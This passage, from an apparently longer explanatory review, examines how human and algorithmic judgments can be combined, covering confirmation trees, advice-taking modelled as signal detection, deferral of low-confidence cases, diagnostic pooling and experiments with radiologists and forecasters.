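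The tree is a majority vote taken in stages. Once the first person and the algorithm agree, a third vote can't change the result, so it isn't needed. Asking all three at the start and counting votes would give the same answers. Checking and pooling can therefore use the same arithmetic and differ only in who sees what and how many people have to work. The formula holds only if the earlier answers don't sway the second person. Someone who sees them may side with the algorithm because of its reputation, or with a colleague out of loyalty, and then the result is no longer a vote of three separate judgments.

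The tree works like a vote in which the algorithm is overruled only when both people disagree with it. In the example, both people are right and the algorithm is wrong in 11.25 cases out of 100, and the reverse is true in 5, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86.25%. The tree beats the algorithm as long as the algorithm's odds of being right are below the square of a person's odds. People who are right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1, so the algorithm's odds must be below 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy.

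The tree is also a compromise between the both-party and either-party rules. In the screening example, sending the 142 split cases to a second reader would catch 9.3 cancers in total and recall only 12 healthy women, if all errors were independent. An organisation can shift this balance by changing the algorithm's threshold for flagging a case. If the algorithm flags every case, a woman is recalled unless both readers say no, so the tree becomes an either-party rule for the two readers. If it flags none, both readers must say yes for a woman to be recalled.

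### When errors overlap

Independent errors are the favourable case. Berger and colleagues model dependence by supposing that the algorithm and the second person each copy the first person's answer in some share of cases and otherwise answer independently. They measure the resulting overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two parties agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. With people still at 75% and the algorithm at 80%, their formulas give these results:

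| Kappa, person and algorithm | Kappa, person and person | Tree | Three people voting | Cases needing a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86.3% | 84.4% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 80.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 81.9% | 84.4% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 17.5% |

When the person and the algorithm tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. If they err independently, an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time. At a kappa of 0.5, it is right only 83% of the time, even though they agree more often. An organisation that judged the tree by how rarely it needed a tie-breaker would therefore prefer the worse version.

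Tie-breaks become less reliable when the two people's answers overlap. At a kappa of 0.5, if the first person is wrong, the second is also wrong 62.5% of the time, up from 25%, so the tie-breaker tends to repeat the error that the algorithm had exposed. With both kinds of overlap at 0.5, the tree is still better than three people voting but worse than the algorithm alone. Berger and colleagues found the same ranking in all six data sets they reanalysed, and in five of them people's answers overlapped more with each other's than with the algorithm's. This pattern favours replacing one of three human voters with an algorithm, but gives less reason to think that two people can improve on a good algorithm.

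### Advice-taking as signal detection

In an advice arrangement, the first person has to settle the disagreement alone, after seeing the algorithm's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how well an observer tells a signal from noise, with correct advice as the signal. When person and algorithm disagree, the hit rate *H* is how often the person switches to the algorithm's answer if it is right, and the false alarm rate *F* is how often they switch if it is wrong. The model assumes that people never change their answer when the algorithm agrees with it.

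With the accuracies used above, the number right out of 100 is

60 + 15(1 − *F*) + 20*H*

Someone who never switches to the algorithm's answer is right 75% of the time, and someone who always switches is right 80% of the time. A person with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25% would match the tree's 86.25%. An independent second person sides with the algorithm at these same rates when it is right and when it is wrong, respectively. So advice matches the tree only if people can judge the algorithm's answer against their own as well as a newcomer can judge the case.

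Across ten data sets, Berger and colleagues estimate that people switched to the algorithm's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the person in the example would end up with 78.8 correct answers, more than the person alone but fewer than the algorithm. Campagner and colleagues' first condition fails here too, because the person keeps a right answer in 12 cases and a wrong one in 13.2.

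Low accuracy could mean that people can't tell good advice from bad, or that they are too reluctant to take any. The model separates the two:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A higher *d′* means better discrimination between right and wrong advice. A positive *c* means a general reluctance to switch, and a negative *c* means a general readiness to switch.

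At rates of 34% and 20%, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63, so these people discriminate weakly and are also reluctant. If they lost the reluctance but kept the same *d′*, their hit rate would rise to 59%, their false alarm rate to 41%, and the score from 78.8 to 80.5. The best possible *c* would give about 81. Matching the tree with a *c* of 0 would take a *d′* of 1.35, three times as high. Telling people to trust the algorithm more would therefore close some of the gap, but most of it comes from poor discrimination.

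The tree loses its advantage when people are bad at the task itself. In one of the ten data sets, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the algorithm 87%. With independent errors, the tree would reach only 69%, while a person who accepted all the advice would reach 87%. The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This test is weaker than it sounds because Berger and colleagues used the measured switching rates in the formula, so the comparisons mainly tested its assumption of independent errors.

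### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

The tree needs a person to read every case. Another check reduces this work by letting the algorithm decide cases where its confidence is above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. The rule's performance is described by its coverage, which is the share of cases the algorithm decides, and its selective risk, which is the algorithm's error rate on those cases.

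Suppose the algorithm judges whether 100 rail lines will open on time. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and 60% confident on the other 40, and its confidence is accurate. Alone, it gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. If an engineer who is right 75% of the time on every kind of line judges the 40 doubtful ones instead, the total rises to 54 + 30 = 84. The algorithm's coverage is then 60% and its selective risk 10%. If a second, equally good engineer is added and errors are independent, the tree would get 85.5 right, but the engineers would have to make 136 judgments instead of 40.

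This result depends on the engineer being as accurate on the doubtful lines as on the others. Lines that are hard for the algorithm may also be hard for people. If the engineer gets 53 of the 60 easy lines right but only 22 of the 40 hard ones, overall accuracy is still 75%, but sending the hard lines to the engineer gives 54 + 22 = 76 correct, which is worse than the algorithm alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rule, which sends a case to the person only if their chance of being right on it exceeds the algorithm's confidence. A single threshold follows this rule only if the person's accuracy hardly varies from case to case. Peng and colleagues' theorem also covers threshold rules, so calibration alone doesn't make them safe.

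The algorithm's confidence must also mean the same thing in use as it did in testing. If new kinds of line appear and the algorithm is right on only 70% of the lines it rates at 90%, it gets 42 of the 60 right and passes none of the 60 on. For language models that state their confidence as a score out of 100, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrects the scores using questions with known answers, then applies the threshold. An overall correction can hide inaccurate confidence in small groups. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical image models, reports research in which confidence looked accurate on average but was so far off for rare conditions that withholding doubtful answers did harm.

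Better calibration of the algorithm can't solve the problem of private information. Suppose three of the algorithm's six errors on the easy lines are cases where the engineer knows that a contractor has gone bankrupt. The engineer is right on 53 of the 60 easy lines, one fewer than the algorithm. If nothing in the algorithm's data distinguishes those three lines, the best rule based on that data assigns all 60 to the algorithm, and nobody asks the engineer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system without access to the person's information generally can't match the ideal rule. They add that a system able to identify every case where the person is better would already contain much of the person's knowledge, and might not need the person. The tree avoids this problem because the engineer answers before anyone decides whose answer counts, but the second engineer must also know about the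 bankruptcy.

The arithmetic also assumes that people judge a case equally well whether or not they know that the algorithm abstained on it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions without AI, with all of an AI's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding them reduced the damage from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more cases. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so a real system, which can use only its own confidence, would choose less well. *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

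## Reanalyses that combine independent judgments after the fact

Researchers can test a rule for combining judgments without running a new experiment. They take data in which people and an algorithm have already judged the same cases separately, apply the rule to those judgments and score the results against the known answers. For example, if 100 dermatologists have each judged an image, any of them can be the first person in a hybrid confirmation tree and any other can be the tie-breaker, which gives 9,900 versions of the tree for that image.

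In an early example, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 4,800 distorted photographs from people and from image-recognition programs. They then combined the answers in pairs, using a statistical model that accounted for each party's confidence. A person paired with a program often did better than two people or two programs, because their judgments were less correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs. But a person paired with AlexNet, one of the weaker programs, did not always beat two people.

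The people in such combinations did not know that anyone would combine their answers. Someone who expects an algorithm to check every answer might take less care, or more. The tie-breaker is also artificial, because that person judged the case as one of a long series without knowing it was in dispute. A real tie-breaker would know that two earlier answers differed, and one who also saw those answers might no longer judge independently. A reanalysis can show how far people's errors overlap with an algorithm's and what results a rule would produce from the recorded answers, but not how people would behave under the rule.

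### The tree against advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the advice arrangement on ten data sets, which hold 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The original experiments had collected judgments both with and without the algorithm's answer, sometimes from different people. Berger and colleagues built the tree from the unaided judgments and used the judgments people made after seeing the algorithm's answer for the advice arrangement.

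The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3.

| Task | Algorithm's accuracy | Tree's lead over advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
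| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| False news headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

Four of the ten intervals include zero, so the consistent direction is better evidence than several of the individual results. The overall lead of 4.45 points also depends heavily on the rearrest data set, which supplies 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. Laypeople recruited online made those predictions from short descriptions of offenders. The overall lead is close to the average when every case counts equally, but the average is 3.4 points when every data set does.

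The tree also uses more labour than advice. Both need one person per case, but the tree needs a second person for 20% to 49% of cases. That is about nine extra judgments for each additional correct answer for the colonoscopy experts, and more than 100 for the beer reviews. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra labour, but they did not test how well advised people would do with the same number of second opinions.

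Accuracy on headlines was low partly because the reanalysis counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, and the algorithm, ChatGPT 3.5, gave that answer for 65% of the true headlines. An organisation using the tree in practice could send the "unsure" headlines straight to a second person.

### Where the gain comes from

The tree does better because it uses more of the algorithm's correct answers, although it catches fewer of the algorithm's errors. The algorithm's answer differed from the first person's in about a third of cases. Among these cases, when the algorithm was right, tie-breakers chose its answer 71% of the time, while advised people switched to it only 34% of the time. When the algorithm was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer 47% of the time and advised people did so 80% of the time.

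In about 21 of every 100 cases, the algorithm disagreed and was right. The tree was correct in 15 of these, and advised people were correct in 7. In about 13 cases, the algorithm disagreed and was wrong. The tree was correct in 6 of these, and advised people were correct in 10. Compared with advised people, the tree therefore gained about eight correct answers and lost about four. The gain was larger because the algorithm was right in 77% of all cases, and so was right in most of the disagreements.

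The 80% mostly reflects advised people's general reluctance to switch, since they also kept their own answer in 66% of the disagreements where it was wrong. Tie-breakers, by contrast, tended to get the same cases wrong as the algorithm, even though the first person had got them right. They were right 71% of the time when the algorithm was right but 47% when it was wrong, and these rates would be equal if people and the algorithm erred independently.

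Some of the switching rates are estimates. In four of the data sets, different people judged with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could not observe anyone changing their mind and inferred the rate from the difference between the groups. They set the rate to zero where every unadvised person already agreed with the algorithm, which may understate how willing advised people were to switch.

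The accuracy of the final answers, which does not depend on this inference, shows the same trade-off. When the algorithm was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. When the algorithm was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no algorithm. If those gaps stayed the same while the algorithm got worse, the tree would no longer be more accurate than advised people once the algorithm's accuracy fell to about 53%. An organisation that adopts the tree therefore needs another way to notice when its algorithm has gone out of date.

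### Explained advice and the choice of tie-breaker

Many designers hope that people will judge an algorithm's advice better if the algorithm explains it. Four of the ten data sets included conditions with explanations, 16 in all, which covered another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues counted 11 conditions in which the tree was more accurate than explained advice, two in which it was about equal and three in which it was less accurate.

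That count overstates the tree's advantage. In three of its 11 wins, including the largest, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the algorithm's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. A win also meant only that the tree's lead was more likely than not to exceed one point. In seven of the other eight wins, the 95% interval for that lead includes zero. The exception is a study of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, in which explanations did not improve on plain advice and the tree did better than both.

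All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance, so a tie-breaker added little. The tree also had its largest lead over plain advice on this task, but when the experimenters told people how accurate the algorithm was, the tree went from 6.6 points ahead to 6.0 points behind.

The tie-breaker's skill matters on other tasks too. For the studies in which the same people had worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted those people into thirds by unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat advice by 17 points when the first person was from the bottom third and by 5.6 when the first person was also from the top. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice, whoever went first. Berger and colleagues suggest saving experienced staff for disputed cases. That would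 suit a hospital, where a senior doctor could settle disagreements between juniors and the algorithm.

### Yes-or-no forecasts of world events

None of those ten data sets involves forecasting world events, but two of the six in the companion paper do. There Berger and colleagues compared the tree with single people, with a vote among three people and with the algorithm alone, but they did not compare it with advice.

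The first forecasting set has 1,055 forecasts by 111 people on 52 yes-or-no questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested people and statistical models on geopolitical questions. They saw past data and news articles where available, but no model's forecast. The algorithm was the competition's best-performing combination of statistical models. Berger and colleagues used only forecasts made at least a week before the answer was due, so that some uncertainty remained. The second set, from ForecastBench, has 21,302 forecasts by 500 people on 422 questions. Its algorithm was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the benchmark in March 2025.

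The tree beat the three-person vote by 10.4 percentage points on the competition questions and by 4.5 on ForecastBench. Across all six data sets it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the vote, and it was more accurate than votes among as many as 15 people. Adding people helped little on the competition questions because people agreed with each other far more than with the algorithm, with a median difference of 0.70 in kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

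On both sets, however, the algorithm alone was more accurate than the tree, so an organisation that cared only about getting the most yes-or-no forecasts right would have done better without people. The tree's advantage over human voting also came partly from tuning. Berger and colleagues counted a person's forecast as a yes if it was above 50%, but for the algorithm they chose whichever cut-off made the tree most accurate. The tree's lead barely changed when they chose the cut-off on some questions and tested it on others, but they never tuned a cut-off for the human vote.

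The reanalysis converts forecasts to yes or no, so it measures only how often they fell on the correct side of the cutoff. It does not show whether a tree could improve on an average when the organisation needs a probability.

### Pooling diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied questions with more than two possible answers in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They pooled 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on an online training platform. The 2,133 cases were written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. All five have since been superseded.

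Each model listed up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each physician gave one diagnosis or a ranked list. Software matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis scored 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of the physician or model that gave the list. With equal weights, a disease that the physician ranked first and the model second would score 1.5 and beat one that the model ranked first and the physician left out. Zöller and colleagues estimated the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. All physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

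Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined beat 85% of physicians, but adding one physician to any of the models still improved its results. Each model's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single physician supplied it in 30% to 38% of those, most often in first place. Single physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models supplied it in 31% to 51% of those.

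Pooling works better for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no questions. If a person and an algorithm are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they must have given the same answer. The medical vocabulary in this study lists more than 83,000 disorders, so two wrong diagnoses can easily differ, while two correct ones reinforce each other. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians therefore helped more than adding another physician.

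Zöller and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, leaving out very hard ones and including too few routine ones. More than half of the physicians were still in training. No physician saw the pooled list, so the study doesn't show whether it would change a final diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adds that medical staff and patients might not accept such a system.

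### Weighting answers by confidence

A pooling rule can also give more weight to whichever party is more confident on a particular case. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this on predictions of neuroscience results. Experts and three Llama 2 language models read two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered findings, and tried to pick the real one. The rule treated each answer as a vote, scaled by the party's confidence and by a weight learned from other cases.

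The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's judgment improved every combination of models. An expert paired with a model also did better than two models. When the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. But on the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams of people and programs. The programs' confidence was high so often that it carried little information.

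Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions that favoured teamwork. They passed over stronger models and used the set of test questions on which people came closest to the models, because a much weaker partner can add little. Zöller and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since adding physicians helped the best model least. Both studies show that adding a somewhat weaker person's judgment can improve an algorithm's results, but neither suggests that this will continue as the gap widens.

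### Sending doubtful fact-checks to people

A strong algorithm may still be weak on some cases, and its confidence may indicate which ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

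The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, without a test of their fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. People needed to check only 15% of the sentences.

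Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the 89.3% is probably a slight overestimate. The combination also beat the AI alone at other thresholds below 74%. The first test also combined human and AI judgments after the fact, because people had rated all 1,918 sentences without knowing which ones were difficult for the AI.

The researchers then ran new experiments in which people checked low-confidence sentences with different kinds of help. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The other kinds of help, including opposing arguments from the AI for each verdict, brought no clear overall gain. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

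With evidence, the majority vote on the 280 sentences was 84.5% accurate, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Some of the improvement from 89.3% probably came from practice, because many of the participants had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and routing doubtful sentences to them gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

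## Experiments in which people see the algorithm's answer

Experiments on the advice arrangement can show what the reanalyses could not: how people behave once they know what the algorithm recommends.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. The table shows how much better or worse, in standard deviations, the combination did than the better of the two alone.

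| Results included | Combination against its better member | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Algorithm better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain of 0.64 standard deviations over people alone may be an overestimate, because the pattern of results suggests that studies in which the algorithm helped people were more likely to be published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the algorithm.

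Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person who is writing or drawing can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In a decision task, as in forecasting, the person and the AI usually each give a complete answer to the same question, and the person has to choose between them.

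The difference between cases where the person was stronger and cases where the algorithm was stronger is much larger. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute it to skilled people knowing when to trust themselves, but the same difference can appear even if people don't vary in that skill. In the signal-detection example, a person who was right 75% of the time and switched at typical rates reached 78.8% with an algorithm that was right 80% of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone. With an algorithm that was right only 70% of the time, the same habits would give 76.5%, which is better than either the person or the algorithm alone.

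Nearly all of these systems used the advice arrangement, so the average loss of 0.23 applies to advice. It does not show what a fixed average of separate judgments would have achieved, or what would have happened if a second person had settled the disagreements. Only three experiments divided the task between person and algorithm beforehand, and their average gain was 0.22 (interval −0.42 to 0.87). Results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular design.

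### Feedback and explanations

In the meta-analysis, neither explaining the algorithm's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use the advice. They recorded how each of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had set up its task. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases and no practice, and did not tell participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave this feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 results.

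When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination of human and algorithm beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. That estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true difference could be zero or negative. When people had explanations without feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31, based on 148 results, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11 that excludes zero. Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the advice was good.

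This evidence is correlational because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues had to compare studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and algorithms. An experimenter who can reveal the right answer after every case has probably chosen a task with clear answers, and advice on such a task may be easier to judge even without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked the other study features recorded in the meta-analysis, and the effect had the same direction in all 12 models, but this check can't cover unrecorded features. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback also come from at most 10 studies, so one unusual study could strongly influence the combined result.

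Three studies published data on each case, which track the same people over time. Participants in these studies came to follow a better-performing algorithm more closely, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Most of the other studies reported only an average over the whole session, which would hide any such improvement.

Forecasters usually get much worse feedback than participants in a laboratory. An engineer who forecasts in March whether a rail line will open by 30 June waits more than three months for one answer, and may make only a few such forecasts a year. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. According to idw's press release on the reanalysis, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), nobody yet knows how far the findings apply to language models, which might give people tailored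 feedback and explanations.

### One weight for every case

A person who sees the algorithm's answer could, in principle, do something that a fixed average can't: rely on the algorithm in ordinary cases and depart from it when they have private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people do this. They hypothesized that people tend to behave like a fixed average instead:

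final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

The weight *w* stays the same from case to case, whether or not the person has information that the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose the algorithm forecasts from construction records that each of two rail lines will cost $100 million, while the engineer, who interprets the same records less accurately, overestimates each by $10 million. On the first line the engineer has no private information and forecasts $110 million. On the second, the engineer also knows about contaminated soil that will add $30 million, and forecasts $140 million. If the engineer gives their own forecast a constant weight of 0.4, the final forecasts are $104 million and $116 million. The best forecasts are $100 million and $130 million, which would require weights of 0 and 0.75. The engineer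 therefore deviates from the algorithm too much on the first line and far too little on the second.

In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to combine these with their own predictions using a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which information the algorithm used. This reduced the error by 25%, even when the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. In a third, they steered participants away from weighting the two predictions and towards deviating from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced the error by 34%.

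Under the last method, the engineer would start from the algorithm's $100 million on both lines and add $30 million on the second for the soil. The estimates would no longer include the engineer's reading of the construction records, which is an improvement only if the algorithm's estimates from those records are better. The engineer also has to know that the soil report is missing from the algorithm's data, or may count the $30 million twice. Outside an experiment, people can easily mistake a hunch for private information, as managers may do when they override a company's forecasts.

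### Radiologists and shared evidence

Experts make another mistake when they and the algorithm have looked at the same evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw an AI's probabilities for only some of the cases, and the patient's clinical history for only some. The AI had only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

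The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided probability was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

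The average effect was zero because gains offset losses. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the AI's predictions, and those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. Someone who used the extra information correctly would not do worse, on average, for any range of AI predictions.

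To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. They fitted this equation:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(*L*)

Here *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would calculate *L* after allowing for any overlap with what they had already learned from the X-ray. The values that best fitted the radiologists' answers were a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, with an *L* that ignored this overlap. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as if it came from separate evidence.

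Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who gives full weight to their own information and too little to the AI's still moves in the right direction, and so benefits from the AI. Ignoring the overlap between the two sets of information can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, the AI's 30% looks like evidence of disease, with an *L* of about 3.9. At the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to 67%. But the AI's 30% already takes the same shadow into account, so it is probably a reason to go below 60%.

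Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap led the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI made those readings worse. In another 52.4%, the direction was right but the evidence looked stronger than it was, and the readings also got slightly worse. The AI improved the remaining 25.1% enough to cancel the losses.

Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Forty-eight percent of the radiologists improved with the AI, but later analyses of the same data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

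Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, assuming that the AI is free and a radiologist costs $10 per patient. For one common abnormality, the best policy gave a radiologist at most about half of the cases, however costly a missed diagnosis was. In most of those cases the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

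Radiologists may give an AI more weight the longer they work with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates don't show which, so some experimenters plant errors in the algorithm's answers.

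### Adding a second opinion

An organisation could give the person a colleague's opinion as well as the algorithm's. The first person would still make the decision and could ignore both opinions, unlike in the hybrid confirmation tree.

The benefit of a second opinion depends on the weight it gets. In the earlier cost example, the engineer's errors had a standard deviation of $10 million and the algorithm's $8 million. If the errors are independent, a plain average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 41. Adding a second engineer who is as accurate as the first lowers it to 29. If the first engineer instead always gives their own forecast 60% of the weight, the variance is 46 with the algorithm's advice alone. Splitting the other 40% equally between the algorithm and the second engineer lowers it only to 43, which is still worse than the plain average of the first engineer and the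 algorithm.

People tend to favor their own information over other people's, not only over an algorithm's. In three experiments in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), pairs of participants gathered separate information about the same question and then shared it. Participants responded substantially less to what their partner had found than to equally relevant information they had found themselves, even when the experimenter passed on the partner's information perfectly or they watched it appear. A colleague's opinion is therefore likely to get too little weight, as the AI's did in the radiology experiment.

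Yaniv (2012) tested a way round this by comparing participants who formed their own opinion before seeing other people's with participants who saw only other people's opinions. The second group gave more accurate estimates in all three studies because they weighted the opinions evenly, whereas the first group stuck to what they already thought. The second group was also less confident and did not realise it had an advantage. All the advisers were people, so the result may not carry over fully to a mixture of human and algorithmic advice. It does suggest that someone who has not made a forecast of their own might be better at combining the engineer's forecast, the colleague's and the algorithm's.

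A second opinion can also be redundant. If the two engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same project files, the plain average of all three forecasts has a variance of 40, barely below the 41 without the second engineer. The radiologists' results suggest that people would overlook the correlation too, and treat a colleague's agreement as new evidence.

### Compared with a formula

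*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared people's use of advice with the best possible use of the same information. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with or without seeing GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its probability were less accurate than they would have been by following it. A formula that combined the AI's probabilities with the assisted participants' own assessments would have avoided 7.7% of their wrong answers, so at least that share came from combining the evidence badly.

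The cause differed from that in the radiology experiment. Participants responded to the AI's probability about as much as they should have, but they trusted their own judgment too much. Telling people that an algorithm is accurate would do little to correct that. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, though this did little harm to their own judgments.

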